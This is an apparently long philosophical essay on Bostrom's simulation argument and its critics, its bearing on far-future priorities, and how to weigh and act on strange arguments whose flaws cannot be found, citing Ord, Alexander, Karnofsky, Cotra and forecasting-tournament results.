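Estimates of the future as large as 10⁵² lives usually assume that most people will be minds running on computers. A civilisation that could run so many minds could also simulate its own past, including people who think they live in the 21st century. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of these claims must then be true:

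1. Almost no civilisation at our level survives long enough to be able to run such simulations.
2. Almost no civilisation that is able to run them is interested in doing so.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Bostrom's simulation argument does not tell us which of the three is true. It rests on a formula for the fraction of people like us who live in simulations:

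*f* = *pqn*/(*pqn* + 1)

*p* is the fraction of civilisations at our level that gain the necessary power, *q* is the fraction of those that run simulations, and *n* is the average number of complete histories each of them simulates. The calculation treats every history, real or simulated, as having the same number of people. If *p* and *q* are both 1% and *n* is a million, there are 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 simulated histories for every real one, so *f* is 100/101, or about 99%. With *n* at a million, *f* falls below 1% only if fewer than about one civilisation in 100 million ever runs simulations.

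A million is a cautious figure for *n*. Bostrom assumes 100 billion people who live 50 years each, with brains that perform 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. That comes to 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations for the whole of human mental life, about ten times the total in his paper. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so it could simulate all of it in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Simulating people's surroundings would add little computation, because simulators have to compute only what people notice.

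The argument also requires simulated people to be conscious, which Bostrom assumes. The philosopher John Searle thought that no program could produce a mind just by running, and remarked that a simulated storm makes nobody wet, as *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) recounts. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) answers that critics must name the physical feature a simulation would lack. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) bets that consciousness depends on two such features, exact timing and large-scale electrical rhythms in the brain, which a computer could represent without having. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that neurons are too noisy for exact timing to matter, and that a computer's parts can affect one another in the same pattern as the rhythms.

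Nobody has settled whether simulations could be conscious, but doubt about this is not enough to dismiss the argument. Godfrey-Smith also doubts that anyone would have a motive to run many simulations. Chalmers points out that someone who sees only a 10% chance that conscious simulations are possible, and an independent 10% chance that civilisations would create many of them, should still see a 1% chance that most people like us are in simulations.

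### From the fraction to our own credence

Bostrom argues that if we learned that 99% of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, we should be 99% confident that we do too, unless something about our experiences suggests which group we are in. He compares this to a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effects. If 60% of people carry it and you have never been tested, you should be 60% confident that you carry it. He adds that if everyone bet on being in the majority, most people would win.

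This is a narrow version of the principle of indifference. It applies only to the question of which person you are in a world whose make-up you know, so it avoids the ambiguity in Bertrand's chord problem. It also doesn't give a probability that we live in a simulation until we decide how likely option 3 is. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide our credence roughly evenly among the three options, which would make that probability about a third. He now calls the probability substantial and usually declines to give a number.

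In *Simulation expectation*, Thomas goes further and argues that we are much more likely to live in a simulation than not. Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows. Suppose that if we are not in a simulation, there is a 1% chance that our descendants will run a million simulations of our period. By Bostrom's rule, being in one of those simulations is a million times as likely as being in the real history that leads to them. The weights are then 10,000 for being in a simulation, 0.01 for being the simulators' real ancestors, and 0.99 for there being no simulations, so the probability that we are in a simulation is about 99.99%.

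Carlsmith objects that this calculation keeps the original ratio of 1 to 99 even though the rule gives us a reason to change it. We could also satisfy the rule by keeping a 99% credence that there are no simulations, putting 1% on being in one, and reducing the chance that we are the simulators' real ancestors to one in 100 million. The rule only forbids being confident both that our descendants will run many simulations of people like us and that we are not in a simulation.

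### Whether the argument undermines itself

Bostrom's estimates of computing power come from physics, which people learned by observing the world around them. But if we might be in a simulation, those observations might tell us only about the simulated world. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, lists three claims that can't all be true, and argues that Bostrom needs the first two:

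- We have good evidence about the physical limits of computers.
- We have no evidence about whether our own hands are physically real or simulated.
- Our evidence about our own bodies is at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computers.

Bostrom needs good evidence about computers to show that simulations could be numerous. He also needs us to have no evidence about our hands, because otherwise we should rely on that evidence and not on the fraction of people in simulations. He therefore has to reject the claim that we can't have good evidence about computers without also having evidence about our hands. Birch finds this claim very plausible, because Bostrom's doubt about our bodies seems to apply equally to his premise about computers.

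Bostrom (2025) replies in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that at least one of the three options is true whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, simulations must be possible, and he takes option 3 to be true. If we are not, our evidence about computers is reliable, and the original reasoning holds.

Birch had already considered a reply of this kind and found two gaps in it. Being in a simulation does not guarantee option 3, because the computers outside might be powerful enough to run only a few simulated minds. The reply also does not support any particular credence. Birch changes the DNA example so that only people without the sequence are sure to hear the true percentage of carriers. If you hear "60%", you can trust the figure only if you are not a carrier, so it gives you no reason to have a 60% credence that you are one. Evidence about computers that we can trust only if we are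 outside a simulation has the same weakness.

A defender could say that the simulators would copy their own physics, since Bostrom has in mind simulations of the simulators' own history. Our evidence about computers would then be reliable even if we are in a simulation, and we could trust it while doubting that we have physical hands. Birch accepts that this would save the argument but sees no reason to expect simulators to copy their physics. They could also make one person believe in planet-sized computers without building any. The defender therefore needs separate evidence that most simulations would accurately reflect the outside world.

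### Comparing similar worlds

Carlsmith raises a related problem by imagining a future government that allows only simulations of squid people. We would seem to know that we are not in one, because we are not squid people. But the simulations in Bostrom's argument also differ from our world, if less dramatically. Probably none of them will contain the exact set of books on Carlsmith's shelves, for example. If we start from the ordinary account of the world and look for the person who sees those books, we find him on the real Earth, before any simulations exist.

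Carlsmith instead compares whole worlds before trusting the ordinary account. In his example, a world contains one real 21st century and nine realistic simulations of it, and in exactly one of the ten, someone called Joe will see a particular set of books. The books are as likely to appear in any one of the simulations as in the real century, so each of the ten possibilities should get a credence of 10%. Joe sees the books whichever possibility is true, so seeing them does not change the odds. If the world has this structure, Joe should therefore have a 90% credence that he is in a simulation.

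This avoids Birch's objection because Joe never has to accept the evidence about computers and then reject the evidence about himself. It depends instead on which worlds we consider similar enough to deserve equal credence, and different descriptions of the worlds can give different answers, as in Bertrand's problem.

The method can also prove too much, because it implies that evidence against simulations would hardly ever count for anything. Suppose all our evidence suggests that nobody will ever run a simulation, because computers are too weak, every government forbids it, and an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth. We could be in a world where all this is true, or in one where an advanced civilisation simulates 10¹⁵ planets on which it only appears to be true. Even if the second world starts out a billion times less likely, it contains 10¹⁵ places where someone could see what we see,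 so we would be a million times as likely to be in it as in the first.

Carlsmith compares this to a Pascal's mugging, since a large enough number of simulated planets can outweigh any evidence. One way to avoid the problem is to apply the method only to worlds with equal numbers of observers. That restriction keeps the result about Joe but does not settle how likely a world with many simulations is. Carlsmith remains wary of the whole approach.

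### Boltzmann brains

Some physical theories predict that in an infinite space, random processes will form human-like brains with false memories infinitely many times. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains. If most minds with experiences like ours formed this way, the same rule would imply that we are probably Boltzmann brains, which hardly anyone can believe.

Chalmers rejects that conclusion with an argument from the physicist Sean Carroll. If I am a Boltzmann brain, my memories of learning physics are false, so I have no reason to accept the theories that predict Boltzmann brains, and therefore no reason to believe I am one. Godfrey-Smith replies that if this argument works against Boltzmann brains, it also works against simulations, because simulators could invent our memories too.

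Chalmers argues that people in a simulation, unlike Boltzmann brains, can still trust science because most of their beliefs are true. On his view, their tables are real tables made of computation, and their memories record things that really happened to them.

This difference matters for beliefs about tables, but the simulation argument depends on a belief about computers outside the simulation. Someone could be right about every object in a simulated world and wrong about what kind of machine is running it. The comparison with Boltzmann brains therefore holds for simulations with invented physics or false memories, but it fails for simulations that copy the physics of the outside world, because their inhabitants' evidence is reliably linked to that world.

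Godfrey-Smith does not think either hypothesis defeats itself. He thinks Carroll's argument fails because a theory that predicts many deluded minds gives us a new reason for doubt. On his view, noticing that this doubt also affects the theory does not restore our earlier confidence. He doubts the simulation hypothesis for other reasons, such as his views about consciousness and the simulators' motives.

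### Recent attempts to disprove the hypothesis

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation. They start from Kurt Gödel's theorem that if a consistent system of axioms can express arithmetic, and a computer could list its axioms, then some true statements cannot be proved within it. They infer that no algorithm could capture every truth about physics, so a simulation, which would be an algorithm, could not reproduce our universe.

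Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, gives a parallel argument about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to simple rules about their neighbours. No procedure can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, so there are truths about the game that no fixed set of axioms can prove. The same reasoning would imply that no computer could run the game, but any laptop can. The computer only has to work out the next step, which doesn't require proving anything about where the pattern will end up. A commenter in the forum thread *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025) makes the same comparison.

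Faizal and colleagues do have one premise that is not true of the Game of Life, which is that nature uses truths no algorithm can reach. If true, that would be a relevant difference. But much of their evidence is that some questions about physical systems are undecidable, such as whether a many-particle system will reach thermal equilibrium. The Game of Life has undecidable questions too, so this evidence does not distinguish it from nature. To support their premise, they would need a physical process that does something no algorithm can compute, and Redden notes that nobody has found one. Even such a process might not rule out a simulation that only looked right to the people inside it.

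Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues from the link between information and energy that it is "(nearly) impossible" that we live in a simulation. According to *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, his calculations show that a universe like ours could not simulate another like it. Bostrom replies that simulators would not need to compute a whole universe, only enough detail to convince the people inside. If a simulation had to include every particle, flight simulators would be impossible too, since none computes every molecule of air. The reply works to the extent that Vazza's figures depend on detail nobody observes.

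Another possible reply is that the simulators' universe might have different physics and allow much more powerful computers. Bostrom mentions this possibility, but relying on it would weaken his argument. If we can't infer anything about the simulators' computers from our physics, he can't use our physics to show that those computers could run huge numbers of simulations.

### The effect on arguments from vast futures

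The simulation argument also bears on the claim that the far future matters overwhelmingly more than the present. Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) points out that the computing power that would make the future enormous could also make simulations of our period numerous. Most of these would probably end early, because the computing power needed for one long simulation could run many short ones. If we are in a short simulation, we can still help the people around us, but we have no far future to improve.

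Suppose there are three simulated Earths for every real one, and a real Earth's future contains on average 6.5 times as much experience as its present. You don't know which kind of Earth you are on. A project that helps people now does some good on all four Earths, while a project aimed at the far future matters only on the real Earth. The advantage of the far future is therefore 6.5/4, or about 1.6, instead of 6.5.

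In general, let *R* be the size of the future relative to the present, and *F* the fraction of future experience that belongs to simulations of periods like ours. There are then *FR* simulated Earths for every real one. Tomasik's ratio of the value of far-future work to that of helping now can be written as

*TDR*/(1 + *FR*)

*T* is higher if future experiences are more intense or easier to influence than present ones. *D* is a discount, because our actions may not help distant generations and people in between may undo them. When *R* is very large, the ratio is close to *TD*/*F*, which does not depend on *R*. A future ten times as large would also contain ten times as many simulated Earths, so the far future gains no further advantage.

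Tomasik guesses that *T* is 10,000, *D* is one in 1,000 and *F* is one in a million:

| Size of the future relative to the present | Advantage of far-future work without simulations | With simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10⁶ | 10 million | 5 million |
| 10¹² | 10¹³ | 10 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10³¹ | 10 million |

On these guesses, working on the far future is still 10 million times as valuable as helping now. But this advantage depends on numbers that nobody knows. If *T* were 1 and *F* were 1%, helping now would be ten times as valuable as working on the far future.

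The same idea offers a reply to Pascal's mugger. In a universe with 3↑↑↑↑3 people, hardly anyone could have sole power over all the others, and most people who heard such a threat would be hearing a lie. The probability that the threat is real should therefore fall about as fast as the number of victims rises. This reply doesn't require capping utility or ignoring small chances.

### Replies to Tomasik

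One might reply that we probably aren't in a simulation, so the far future still dominates. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that civilisations ever simulate periods like ours, and that the future is 10³⁰ times as large as the present. If I think of myself as one person, I have about a 99% chance of being on a real Earth with a vast future, and far-future work keeps an advantage of about 10³¹.

Tomasik replies that I should think of my choice as made by all my copies at once, since they reason exactly as I do. Given the 1% chance, helping now then does good on an expected 10²² simulated Earths, and the advantage of the far future falls to about a billion. The strength of his argument therefore depends heavily on a disputed question about how to make decisions. People who count only their own effects will still put the far future first unless they are almost certain that they are in a simulation.

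Another reply is that simulated people may not be conscious, in which case helping them does no good. But most of the people in the largest estimates of the future population would also be minds running on computers. Anyone who dismisses simulated people for this reason must also exclude those future minds, which removes much of the reason for putting the far future first.

Simulations might also last much longer than Tomasik expects. He answers that a civilisation can't simulate more experience than its own computers can support, so the real far future should usually be larger than the simulated ones. This makes long simulations less important. Long simulations would also strengthen the case for focusing on the far future, because the people in them would have futures worth improving.

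Some help given now might do less good than it seems. One of Tomasik's examples of short-term work is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there. If simulators spent most of their computing power on animals, having 10% fewer animals might let them run about 10% more Earths, which would cancel most of the benefit. He thinks things like weather and soil might take most of the computing power instead, and that scientists might not want more simulations just because each one needed less computing power. The objection does not apply to improving animals' lives without changing their numbers.

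### What acting on the conclusion would change

Someone who became convinced that we live in a simulation would have little reason to change their daily life. Bostrom recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to people and animals. The best way to predict what will happen next is still to study the world we see, whatever it is made of.

The risk that the simulation might end matters more for a few unusual decisions. Simulators might stop a simulation before its inhabitants could run simulations of their own that need a lot of computing power. The philosopher Greene argues that this risk is a reason to doubt that creating such simulations would be worthwhile, and that physicists should also consider it before running experiments to test whether our world is simulated.

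Tomasik's argument mainly affects the case for projects whose benefits would arrive only in the distant future. Preventing an AI catastrophe in the next few decades would also save people alive now, and that benefit would recur in any simulation that included the same danger and lasted long enough. A donor who supports such work for the sake of the 8 billion people now alive would have no reason to stop, but one who supports it only for the sake of 10⁵⁰ future people would have to multiply that number by the chance that we can affect them.

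## What to believe and do when a strange argument has no known error

Some strange arguments have survived every test so far. Philosophers still disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with the case for fanaticism, and a careful reader may find no mistake in an argument that AI will kill everyone. Failing to find a mistake doesn't prove that there isn't one, but the reader still has to decide how much to believe and what to do.

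### Allowing for undetected errors

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a probability has calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. If *X* is the conclusion and *A* is the claim that the argument is sound, our credence in *X* should be

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose an argument implies a 99.9% probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, but we think there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, we would put the risk at 5%. Our credence in a catastrophe should then be 0.999 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 71%.

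The 99.9% makes little difference to this result. If the argument gave 95% instead, our credence would still be 68%. The chance of a flaw matters much more, because raising it from 30% to 60% would reduce our credence to about 43%.

A 30% chance of a flaw is not especially high for a long argument, since ten steps with an independent 3.5% chance of error each are enough to produce it. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the best. They also cite a study that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Arguments about superintelligence probably contain more undetected errors, though nobody has measured how many, because nobody can repeat the arrival of superintelligence the way other scientists can repeat those calculations.

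The formula also counts against extreme confidence that something is safe. A report might put the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and the risk would be one in 1,000 if it were, the overall risk is about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to particle colliders, and notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Any realistic chance of a mistake is far larger than that. One American collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in its safety case. The case relied on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

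Some people worried that the formula proves too much. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, so perhaps we should never drop one. Ord and colleagues answer that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Colliders are different because physicists have described ways in which they might do harm. This cancellation argument helps less against Pascal's mugger, whose threat makes one choice look at least slightly more dangerous than the other. The formula gives a credence but no rule for acting on a very small one.

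Independent arguments can reduce the chance of error. If a second argument for the same conclusion also has a 30% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 9%, and our credence in the conclusion rises from 71% to about 91%. The 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider took this approach. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that they would keep their electric charge if they didn't, and that if both claims were wrong, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed dense stars. Arguments about AI are often less independent. Several assume that advanced systems will pursue long-term goals, so an error in that assumption would weaken all of them.

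### Ignoring arguments we cannot judge

To use the formula, we have to estimate how likely an argument is to be flawed. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a Slate Star Codex essay first posted in 2013, Scott Alexander describes being unable to do this. He read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history around planetary disasters, and it seemed obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and then so did the replies to them.

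Alexander escaped by reading other cranks, who were just as convincing but contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. In effect, he discovered that "I find this convincing, so it is probably true" proves too much when applied to his reading of ancient history. He now accepts what archaeology professors believe and ignores arguments against their views, even ones he can't answer.

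The reasoning is sound if arguments for false conclusions convince us as often as arguments for true ones, since being convinced is then no evidence that a conclusion is true. But if arguments convince us 90% of the time when their conclusions are true and 30% of the time when they are false, being convinced should raise a 5% credence to about 14%.

Alexander follows this policy only in fields he knows little about and that are notorious for misleading arguments. He thinks most people should follow it far more widely, but he admits that it has a drawback. People who never learn to ignore arguments are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but only they can discover that something basic is wrong. He notes that to people from some backgrounds, the claim that astrology *doesn't* work sounds weird.

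A law student who commented on the essay gives an example that supports the policy. While researching the history of eugenics, the student found that judges and scientists had made very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, Pierce Butler was the only dissenter, and he gave no reasons. The student wonders whether he was relying on his Catholicism. Being unmoved by clever arguments served Butler well here, but the student thinks he was wrong about everything else, so the case doesn't show that stubbornness is generally reliable.

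Alexander's policy is harder to apply to AI. He could defer to archaeologists because they largely agree, whereas leading AI researchers disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Also, someone who ignores an argument keeps the credence they had before, which need not be close to zero. A person who already put the risk of catastrophe at 5% would still have good reason to support precautions.

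### Judging an idea by the people who believe it

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski uses Alexander's essay in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He asks us to imagine that people in funny robes come to the door and, after an hour, completely persuade us that a UFO will arrive in two years. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and from everything we have experienced, we know that they belong to a cult. Cegłowski calls this the outside view, in which we ignore an argument's content and look at its form and context.

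Cegłowski thinks the belief in dangerous superintelligence looks bad from the outside. Its followers expect a godlike being, offer several routes to immortality, and multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities to argue that nothing else matters. He also argues against the idea directly, but he thinks these signs should make us hesitate even if we find the case for it persuasive.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. The reply accepts that most people who expected the world to be transformed soon have been wrong, and that an idea's looking cranky is some evidence against it. But it holds that once we have examined the arguments, we no longer need to give much weight to how their supporters look. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many others had wrongly believed they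 could fly would have lost money. And if the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that his work would save a billion lives, anyone relying on the outside view would have rejected the prediction, because almost nobody in history could truthfully say the same.

Cegłowski's own opening example supports MIRI. In 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, and calculated that it would not. They too were a group of brilliant people in a remote compound who thought they might be about to change the world or end it. Cegłowski calls their concern legitimate and trusts their answer because physicists understood nuclear reactions fairly well. That is a good reason, but it is based on the physics rather than on what the people were like.

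However, MIRI's reply assumes that we can tell good arguments from bad ones once we hear them. Cegłowski describes himself as "an incredibly persuadable person" who used to drive home from the airport terrified by radio programmes about UFOs. Someone like that learns little from being persuaded and should keep giving weight to the robes, while an engineer who can check the claims herself should give the robes less weight.

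### One chain of reasoning or many perspectives

*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposes a way to take a strange argument seriously without letting it decide everything. Sequence thinking puts every consideration into a single model and accepts the model's conclusion. Cluster thinking looks at a decision from several perspectives and limits each one's weight according to how robust it is, meaning how likely it is to survive further information and thought.

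Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. To allow for errors, a sequence thinker might halve the estimate for the vaccines twice and cut the estimate for space research by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn. This leaves a quarter of the vaccine estimate and one part in 8,000 of the space estimate. Space research still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as large, which is easy when the estimate includes trillions of future lives.

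A cluster thinker would count the calculation as one uncertain point in favour of space research. The vaccine charity's better track record and support from experts are more reliable points on the other side. On this approach, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as good.

Cluster thinking protects us from an error that the formula may not account for. If we have overlooked a necessary condition, a long calculation may be wrong by a factor of thousands, and we would have to guess the correction using the same judgement that produced the mistake. Karnofsky compares this to a drunk person thinking of a clever reason to jump from a height. That person should not try to work out exactly how much to discount the reason.

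The main difficulty is choosing the limits. We could treat expert opinion and a charity's track record as two perspectives or as one, and the method has no rule for deciding which is right. Giving extra weight to what seems normal can also protect bad customs. Karnofsky admits he was slow to accept several ideas he now considers very important, including some about global catastrophic risks, because they looked like naive chains of logic. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking overall, since it produces new ideas and makes assumptions easy to criticise, but he prefers cluster thinking for the final decision.

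Karnofsky also explains how to persuade a cluster thinker who can find nothing wrong with an argument but still gives it little weight. One can improve the evidence for its premises or find a different kind of argument for the same conclusion. Showing again that the argument has no visible flaw will not help.

### Where to stop

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared the problem to a train ride to "crazy town". Each stop is a stranger conclusion that follows from premises the passengers have already accepted. Some people get off before the conclusion that only preventing human extinction matters, and those who stay on may face stranger ones later.

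In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra describes two ways a foundation could divide money between worldviews. It could estimate how much is at stake according to each worldview, multiply by its credence in that worldview, and give everything to the one with the highest result. Or it could split the money in proportion to its credences. With $100 million and a 20% credence that the far future matters most, it would probably spend all the money on the far future under the first method and $20 million under the second.

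In *Getting on a different train*, McLaughlin doubts that people can choose how far to follow a moral theory toward strange conclusions. If a theory covers every situation and gives any weight to total welfare, then either extra welfare soon becomes almost worthless or total welfare eventually outweighs everything else. McLaughlin also discusses the philosopher Thomas Hurka's example of a button that has a 51% chance of doubling all the good in the world and a 49% chance of destroying the world. Each press increases the expected total by 2%, but the chance that the world survives ten presses is only about one in 840.

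McLaughlin answers that we have to find a principle's limits by studying how it works in particular settings, since we can't derive them from a higher principle. Physicists similarly used Newton's mechanics successfully for two centuries before learning where it fails. But they had experiments to show that it fails for electrons, whereas in ethics we have mainly our intuitions, and accepting the argument would mean giving those up.

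A commenter on *When to get off the train to crazy town* describes facing this difficulty. He had concluded that the best possible future was one in which an AI filled the universe with tiny chips in constant bliss. Then he noticed that the idea made him sad, and decided that utilitarianism only approximated his values. Yet he could find no reason to trust this feeling while dismissing others, such as the feeling that humans matter much more than animals, and he called the choice "totally arbitrary".

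In *The train to crazy town*, Chappell (2026) defends splitting resources between worldviews. He thinks going "all in" on whatever has the highest expected value may suit an ideal agent but is too risky for the rest of us. Splitting resources doesn't require us to decide where to stop following an argument towards strange conclusions. It also avoids one problem with counting perspectives, because each worldview's share depends on our credence in it, so dividing a worldview in two leaves its total share unchanged. A worldview in which we have almost no credence gets almost nothing, however high the stakes would be if it were true.

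The method suits disagreements about what matters, but not ordinary uncertainty about facts. A city with a 1% chance of flooding should not automatically spend 1% of its budget on flood defences, because the right amount depends on what the defences cost and how well they work. People also have to choose their credences in worldviews, and may choose them to get the answer they want. On Tarsney's permissive view, some of this freedom is harmless, because reasonable people may differ over whether to take a long shot.

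Strangeness is an especially poor reason to reject a conclusion when every alternative is strange too. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that every full account of how minds fit into the world is bizarre. If minds are purely physical, we may have to accept consciousness in some very unlikely systems. If they are not, we have to say which animals have a non-physical mind and how it moves their bodies. So someone who rejects a theory of consciousness just because it is bizarre would have to reject all its rivals too. The same reasoning applies to fanaticism, since denying it also has strange implications. It applies less to AI takeover, because the claim that people will stay in control is not bizarre.

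### How well a sense of absurdity predicts

In 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened on the 38 questions that had been settled by 2025. They gave these average probabilities to four levels of AI performance that AI went on to reach:

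| AI achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

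Skilled forecasters therefore greatly underestimated the chance of rapid AI progress, and experts did only somewhat better. This is a good reason not to dismiss a claim about what AI will be able to do just because it sounds far-fetched. The evidence is weaker than it would be if the four failures were independent, since one mistake about the pace of progress could explain them all. It also concerns what AI can do, not whether AI will be dangerous.

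The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. The median expert forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast was 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

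Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The argument had a plausible mechanism, since population was growing fast and farmland was limited. Famines did kill millions of people in that decade, but far fewer than predicted, partly because high-yield crops such as the agronomist Norman Borlaug's wheat greatly increased harvests. People who thought Ehrlich's prediction absurd were right, but the same instinct would have led them to reject a prediction that Borlaug's work would help feed a billion people.

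The expectation that things will go on much as before is usually right, but it can fail badly when a technology is changing quickly. We can't solve this problem by listening to whoever has predicted best so far. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on settled questions and their views about long-term risks to humanity.

### From belief to action

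A 5% credence in catastrophe can be enough to justify a cheap precaution, while a 71% credence may not be enough to justify breaking the law. Researchers who meet a disturbing argument and can't find the error in it could proceed as follows:

1. Write down a credence in the conclusion, including the chance of an undetected flaw and what you would believe without the argument.
2. Look for a parallel argument with a false conclusion, and ask someone who rejects the original to look too.
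3. Pay other people to check the premises.
4. In the meantime, prefer steps that you can reverse.
5. Demand much stronger support before doing anything very costly or breaking an important rule.

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to cancel a project permanently because of the argument that left us 71% confident in its conclusion. Cancelling would gain 100 units of value if the conclusion is true and lose 200 if it is false. The expected value is 0.71 × 100 − 0.29 × 200, or 13 units, so cancelling looks slightly better than continuing. Now suppose a review uses up 5 units, never rejects a true conclusion, and exposes a false one half the time. If the company pauses for the review and cancels only if the conclusion survives, the expected value rises to 71 − 29 − 5, or 37 units.

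Ord and colleagues recommend several ways to check an argument about a risk. Other researchers can repeat the calculations independently or try to reach the same result from a different theory. One team can defend the estimate while another tries to refute it, with each revising its work in response. If the theory also predicts smaller, more common accidents, researchers can compare those predictions with the record. They can decide what to check first by asking both sides which claims would change their minds. MIRI lists five such claims, including that an agent can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent.

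Publishing an argument is often better than quietly acting on it. Karnofsky thinks most new ideas are flawed but contain something useful, so the benefit comes from letting other people test and improve them. He gives the example of GiveWell's early recommendations, which underestimated the cost of saving a life. Much of the value of following them came from helping GiveWell become more reliable.

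Rule-breaking needs stronger support because the person who estimates the chance of a flaw is usually the person the argument has convinced. In the cancelled-project example, if the real chance of a flaw is 60% instead of 30%, the expected value of cancelling falls from a gain of 13 units to a loss of 71. Alexander suggests that some educated people become terrorists because they have never learned to distrust a good argument. Karnofsky's rule is that worse means require a more robust case for the end, and a larger claimed benefit does not make a case more robust.

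A researcher who fears that a company is about to release a dangerous model can refuse to work on it, warn a regulator or publish the argument. If the argument is wrong, other people can still point out the mistake before much harm is done. If the researcher destroys the company's computers instead, the damage will be done before anyone can point out the mistake.
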